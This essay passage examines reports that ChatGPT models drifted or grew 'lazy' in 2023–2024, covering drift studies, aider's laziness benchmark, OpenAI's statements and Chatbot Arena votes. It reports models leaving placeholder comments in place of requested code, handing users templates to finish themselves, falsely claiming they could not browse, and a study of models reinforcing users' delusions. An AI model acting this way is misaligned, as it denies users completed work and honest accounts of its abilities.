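Chen, Zaharia and Zou claimed much less. Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse. Zaharia confirmed to Narayanan and Kapoor that the team was not suggesting OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 intentionally. The study's data could not have shown a motive, and a deliberate attempt to save money would be an odd explanation for code that was longer and more often correct.

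Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have been trying to make GPT-4 safer and had accidentally made its answers about prime numbers less wordy. This is consistent with the shorter refusals and greater resistance to jailbreaks, but it remains a guess because OpenAI did not explain what it had changed in the fine-tuning.

### Measuring drift since 2023

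Later researchers have also struggled to interpret changes in a model's answers. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the API and half in ChatGPT, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

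OpenAI provides these API models for studying ChatGPT's behavior, but they did not reproduce it. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API, and its harmful behavior was about half as intense. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the difference was smaller. Chen and colleagues' results therefore may not have held for ChatGPT subscribers, and because the gap can go in either direction, there is no simple way to correct for it.

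Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 twice through the same API alias, two months apart, and found that its behavior had completely reversed. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had dated snapshots, so they knew which two models they were comparing.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that drift studies need the checks a laboratory would apply to a new scale. One is to compare two samples from an unchanged model (a null test) to see how much they differ by chance. Another is to fine-tune a model by known amounts to see how small a change the test can detect. With these checks, Kaplan could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models, but he has not yet applied the method to a company's own updates.

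As Kaplan notes, the 2023 study contained something close to a null test. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice, 2.8% of its answers changed, and 7.0% changed when they did the same with the June version. Between the March and June versions, about 27% changed, far more than chance would explain. But the researchers did not state how small a change their tests could detect. That hardly matters for a fall from 97.6% to 22.1%, but a gain of 2.6 points on 467 visual puzzles could easily be noise.

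How much drift a test measures can depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. Kaplan also fine-tuned a reasoning model on harmful medical advice, and its answers barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. In the 2023 math tests, GPT-4 reasoned before answering in March but not in June, so the headline scores reflect a change in how it answered as well as a change of model.

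It is probably too late for outsiders to run the missing comparisons. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists 26 March 2026 as the shutoff date for the March GPT-4 snapshot, and OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that no longer accepts requests through the standard API. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can still rescore the responses with "[Yes]" counted as correct, or check whether the composites that March GPT-4 recognized were mostly even numbers and multiples of 5.

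## Lazy GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 to April 2024

The second wave of complaints was mostly about unfinished work. Programmers who asked GPT-4 for code found comments like "…add logic here…" instead of the logic. Others received a sample and advice on producing the rest themselves. Semafor reported that the founder Matthew Wensing asked for 50 lines of code, got a few examples to use as a template, and told his followers that GPT had become "more resistant to doing tedious work". Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* described similar posts by Rohit Krishnan, who said the chatbot had refused several of his queries.

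Some complaints from around the same time don't fit the word "lazy". *Sam Altman says ChatGPT 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024), in Fortune, quoted a Reddit user whose ChatGPT ignored a limit of three or four sentences and wrote ten. Another user's ChatGPT replied that it couldn't browse the internet, then did so after the user typed "yes you can".

The complaints spread in the second half of November 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo on the 6th. But people had called GPT-4 lazy in June, and earlier models had also left out code. Aider is a free programming tool that sends a user's files to a language model and applies the edits it returns. Its *Release history* shows that a version released before GPT-4 Turbo included a stronger prompt to stop GPT-3.5 from skipping code. So GPT-4 Turbo can't have introduced the problem, though it may have made it much more common.

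### OpenAI's posts of 8 December

OpenAI (2023) responded on X at 4:24 a.m. UTC on 8 December (the evening of 7 December in California). It said it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 getting lazier and that "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th". It added that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", that "model behavior can be unpredictable", and that it was looking into a fix.

The ChatGPT account posted these words, though Nagpaul attributed them to Sam Altman. The replies are addressed to @ChatGPTapp, and one calls Altman "your guy". Search Engine Roundtable (2023) also credited the posts to that account. They are therefore company statements by an unknown writer.

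Many readers were puzzled, and one asked how a model could change its behavior if nobody had changed anything. Another asked, "Are you sure nothing changed". In a follow-up, OpenAI explained that it did not mean the model had "somehow changed itself" since 11 November. It said that differences in behavior could be subtle and that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded", so customers and employees might take a long time to notice.

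The two statements are compatible because they concern different periods. OpenAI was comparing the model of 8 December with the model of 11 November, when GPT-4 Turbo was already out. A subscriber who thought ChatGPT had worked better in October was comparing GPT-4 Turbo with its predecessor. If GPT-4 Turbo was lazier from its release, it would have stayed that way without any updates after 11 November. Complaints could also have peaked later without a further change, since people need time to run into a problem that affects only certain prompts.

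OpenAI didn't say what it had changed on 11 November, and its statement about the model didn't cover the system prompt or the rest of the app. A week earlier, Semafor had reported that a known software bug was responsible for at least some of the trouble, according to public statements by two OpenAI employees. The December posts didn't mention the bug.

OpenAI also said that such a difference could arise from variation between training runs. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that OpenAI acknowledged in these posts that runs can differ in personality, test results and even political bias. OpenAI called training a chat model an "artisanal, multi-person effort". On 9 December it added that it evaluates each new model with offline tests and with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results.

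In July, Peter Welinder had suggested that people were merely noticing old faults. OpenAI now accepted that the new model might be worse for some prompts, though it still gave no figures for how many.

### Counting the missing code

Paul Gauthier, who created aider, tried to measure the problem in December 2023. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks that he designed to provoke lazy coding. On his older test of 133 short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only the two or three with the most code, so he wanted the new tasks to use long files.

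Gauthier wrote a script to search nine popular open-source projects for large classes (a class is a bundle of related functions, called methods). In each task, the model had to move one method out of its class, make it a stand-alone function, and update any code that called it. The work is tedious but needs little thought, since the model can copy nearly all of the method unchanged.

To detect omissions, the test converts the edited file into a syntax tree, in which each node represents a piece of the program, such as a variable or an addition. Comments don't appear in the tree. If the original method had 150 nodes and the model replaced most of it with "…include original method body…", the new function would have far too few. The test requires

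- a file that is valid Python;
- a stand-alone function with the right name and about as many nodes as the old method;
- a class that still exists and has shrunk by about the same number of nodes.

Gauthier acknowledged that this doesn't prove the edit is correct. But the results agreed well with another sign of laziness, new comments containing an ellipsis.

He tested each model with two edit formats. In aider's existing format, the model quoted a block of old code and then wrote its replacement. In the other, a simplified version of the "unified diff" common among programmers, it marked deleted lines with a minus sign and new lines with a plus sign.

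| | Old format | Unified diff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November | 20% | 61% |
| Tasks on which it wrote lazy comments | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4, June | 26% | 59% |
| GPT-4, June, counting only tasks that fit | 36% | 82% |

The last row is a calculation from Gauthier's figures. About 28% of the tasks (25 of 89) exceeded the June model's 8,000-token limit, so it could not score above 72%. Dividing its scores by 0.72 gives its success rate on the 64 tasks that fit.

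GPT-4 Turbo's scores cover all 89 tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with that row, but they limit how well it could have done on the 64 shorter tasks. In the old format it passed about 18 tasks. Even if all 18 were among the shorter ones, it would have passed only 28% of those, against 36% for the June model. That is a gap of at least five tasks, and a gap of only five could easily be chance. With unified diffs it passed about 54, and it could have matched the June model's 82% on the shorter tasks only if it failed nearly all of the 25 long ones. So the June model was probably better at the tasks it could fit, while GPT-4 Turbo could attempt files that were too long for the June model to read.

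The scores also measure more than laziness. In the old format, GPT-4 Turbo failed about 71 tasks but wrote lazy comments on only 12, so most of its failures must have had another cause, such as edits that aider could not apply. With unified diffs, it completed about 36 more tasks, while the number with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4, so most of the improvement in the score probably came from cleaner edits. The article gives no count of lazy comments for the June model, the figure most needed to judge whether GPT-4 Turbo was lazier.

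Gauthier suggested that the format helped because programs usually read diffs, which makes the model less likely to leave informal notes for a person. This is a guess, but the same model could finish many more tasks when the tool asked for the edits differently, which shows that much of the problem was the model's behavior.

Under OpenAI's post, one user recommended telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers", which supposedly made it write everything out. Gauthier tested a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatized by truncated code, and it lowered the scores in both formats. He tested these pleas together, so one of them might still help by itself, or help in the ChatGPT app. But the anecdotes are weak evidence, because ChatGPT's answers vary randomly and a second try might have been complete without the plea.

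### Was it on a winter break?

Someone replying to OpenAI's post wondered whether language models could get seasonal depression. The idea is somewhat plausible because a model learns from text that people wrote, people often do less work in December, and ChatGPT's system prompt included the current date. The model might therefore have imitated people's lower effort at that time of year.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this through the API, and Willison quoted his results. Lynch asked GPT-4 Turbo to implement a machine-learning method without libraries, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Over 477 answers for each date, the average length was 4,298 when the prompt said May and 4,086 when it said December. A difference this large would hardly ever arise by chance if the date had no effect (p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷).

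Lynch didn't state a unit, but it must be characters. awacke1's *GPT 4 0125 Preview Results* quotes OpenAI's description of the January version of GPT-4 Turbo, which could return at most 4,096 tokens. The November version had the same limit, so its answers could not have averaged 4,298 tokens. The difference was therefore 212 characters, or about 5%, which is perhaps five or six lines of code.

The effect is not large, despite the tiny p-value. The p-value and the number of answers imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, three times the difference between the averages. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random December answer would be shorter than a random May answer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the date made no difference.

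Ian Arawjo, a researcher, repeated the test and could not reproduce a statistically significant difference. One failed replication doesn't prove Lynch wrong. A replication would need about 140 answers for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Still, Lynch used a single prompt, and the date could affect answers to that prompt because of a quirk in its wording, without affecting answers to others.

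Even if Lynch's result is real, it explains little. A program can be 5% shorter and still be complete, but users were complaining about answers that left out most of the work. The complaints also began in November, before the date in the system prompt had changed to December, and they returned in March. The theory doesn't explain why the date would affect GPT-4 Turbo more than the model it replaced.

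The earlier suspicion that OpenAI was saving money also returned. Semafor pointed out that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI computation while it was short of capacity. In mid-November the company had paused new subscriptions because it could not keep up with demand. But Semafor found no evidence of a deliberate strategy. Gauthier also found lazy coding in the API, where OpenAI had less reason to shorten answers because it charges by the token. That doesn't rule out the money motive, since OpenAI could have trained a model to save money in the app and then sold the same model to developers.

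The output limit may have played a part. GPT-4 Turbo could accept 128,000 tokens but output only 4,096, so it sometimes had to skip the unchanged parts of a long file to fit its answer in. The limit would not explain the failure to write Wensing's 50 lines, which would have needed perhaps a tenth of it.

### The update that was supposed to fix it

On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-0125-preview. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) said that the snapshot "completes tasks like code generation more thoroughly". The announcement also adopted users' word for the problem, saying the snapshot was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task".

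OpenAI published no measurements with this claim and, as The Decoder noted, gave no detail about what it had fixed. It didn't explain the cause then and does not appear to have done so since. OpenAI also said in the announcement that over 70% of requests from GPT-4 API customers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. Those customers evidently either didn't encounter the laziness or didn't find it bad enough to give up the lower price and longer inputs.

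On 4 February Altman posted that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy". Nagpaul linked the post to a software update, and Altman was presumably announcing that the improvement had reached ChatGPT.

Gauthier ran Aider's laziness benchmark on the January model and found it lazier than the November one, according to a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor. Aider added support for the January model but left its GPT-4 Turbo shortcut pointing to the November one. By March, Business Insider was again reporting complaints of truncated code from people who had explicitly asked for the complete code. One wrote on OpenAI's forum that the model had "become unusable".

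OpenAI released another version of GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April. According to aider's release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *github Aider-AI/aider v0.28.0*, it scored 34.1% on the laziness benchmark, "significantly worse" than the two earlier GPT-4 Turbo models. The November model had scored 61%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the short exercises, the April model scored 61.7%, about the same as GPT-4 from June and below both earlier Turbo versions. Aider therefore kept the November model, which had provoked the original complaints, as its default.

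The unified diff format may favor the November model over its successors in this ranking, because Gauthier developed the format while testing that model and tried many alternatives before choosing it. The April model's 34.1% is still above the 20% that the November model scored in the old format. Aider's results are good evidence that the updates didn't fix lazy coding in aider, but they can't show whether ChatGPT left fewer answers unfinished after February.

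### Why voters preferred the lazy model

GPT-4 Turbo clearly outscored earlier versions of GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena's blind votes. In late March 2024, Tom's Guide listed the November version at 1251 points from 54,141 votes. That was 66 points above GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot and 93 above its June 2023 snapshot. Those gaps correspond to expected win rates of 59% and 63% against the older versions.

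The January version scored 1248, so the repair did not visibly change how voters rated the model. Hi-Network's *GPT-4 Turbo reclaims the best AI model crown from Anthropic's Claude 3* reported that the April version led the Arena overall and in coding on 13 April, four days after aider had called it significantly worse at coding than its predecessors. The April version also did well on tests with correct answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 2024)* ranks it first among the 47 models tracked at its release and reports a score of 47% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 40% for the January version.

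These results can all be true, because rare tasks have little effect on an average. Suppose 5% of Arena votes concern long coding jobs, and GPT-4 Turbo loses four out of five of those to the June snapshot. It would still win 63% overall if it won 65% of the other votes. Visitors may also miss omissions in the coding category, since they can vote for an answer that looks clear and well explained without running the code. In aider's test, by contrast, any function that is missing its contents fails.

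Developers had much the same argument on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *GPT-4-Turbo models perform better the older GPT-4 models in LMSys benchmark*. One asked whether people wanted "a conversationalist, or a workhorse". Another objected that Arena voters usually judge a single reply, which doesn't test how well a model follows a developer's instructions or handles long inputs. He thought the newer models had got worse at both.

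OpenAI's A/B tests could have missed the problem for the same reason. If GPT-4 Turbo's answers were better for most users, the average across all users would have supported releasing it, even if it had become much worse for the minority who needed several hundred lines of finished code.
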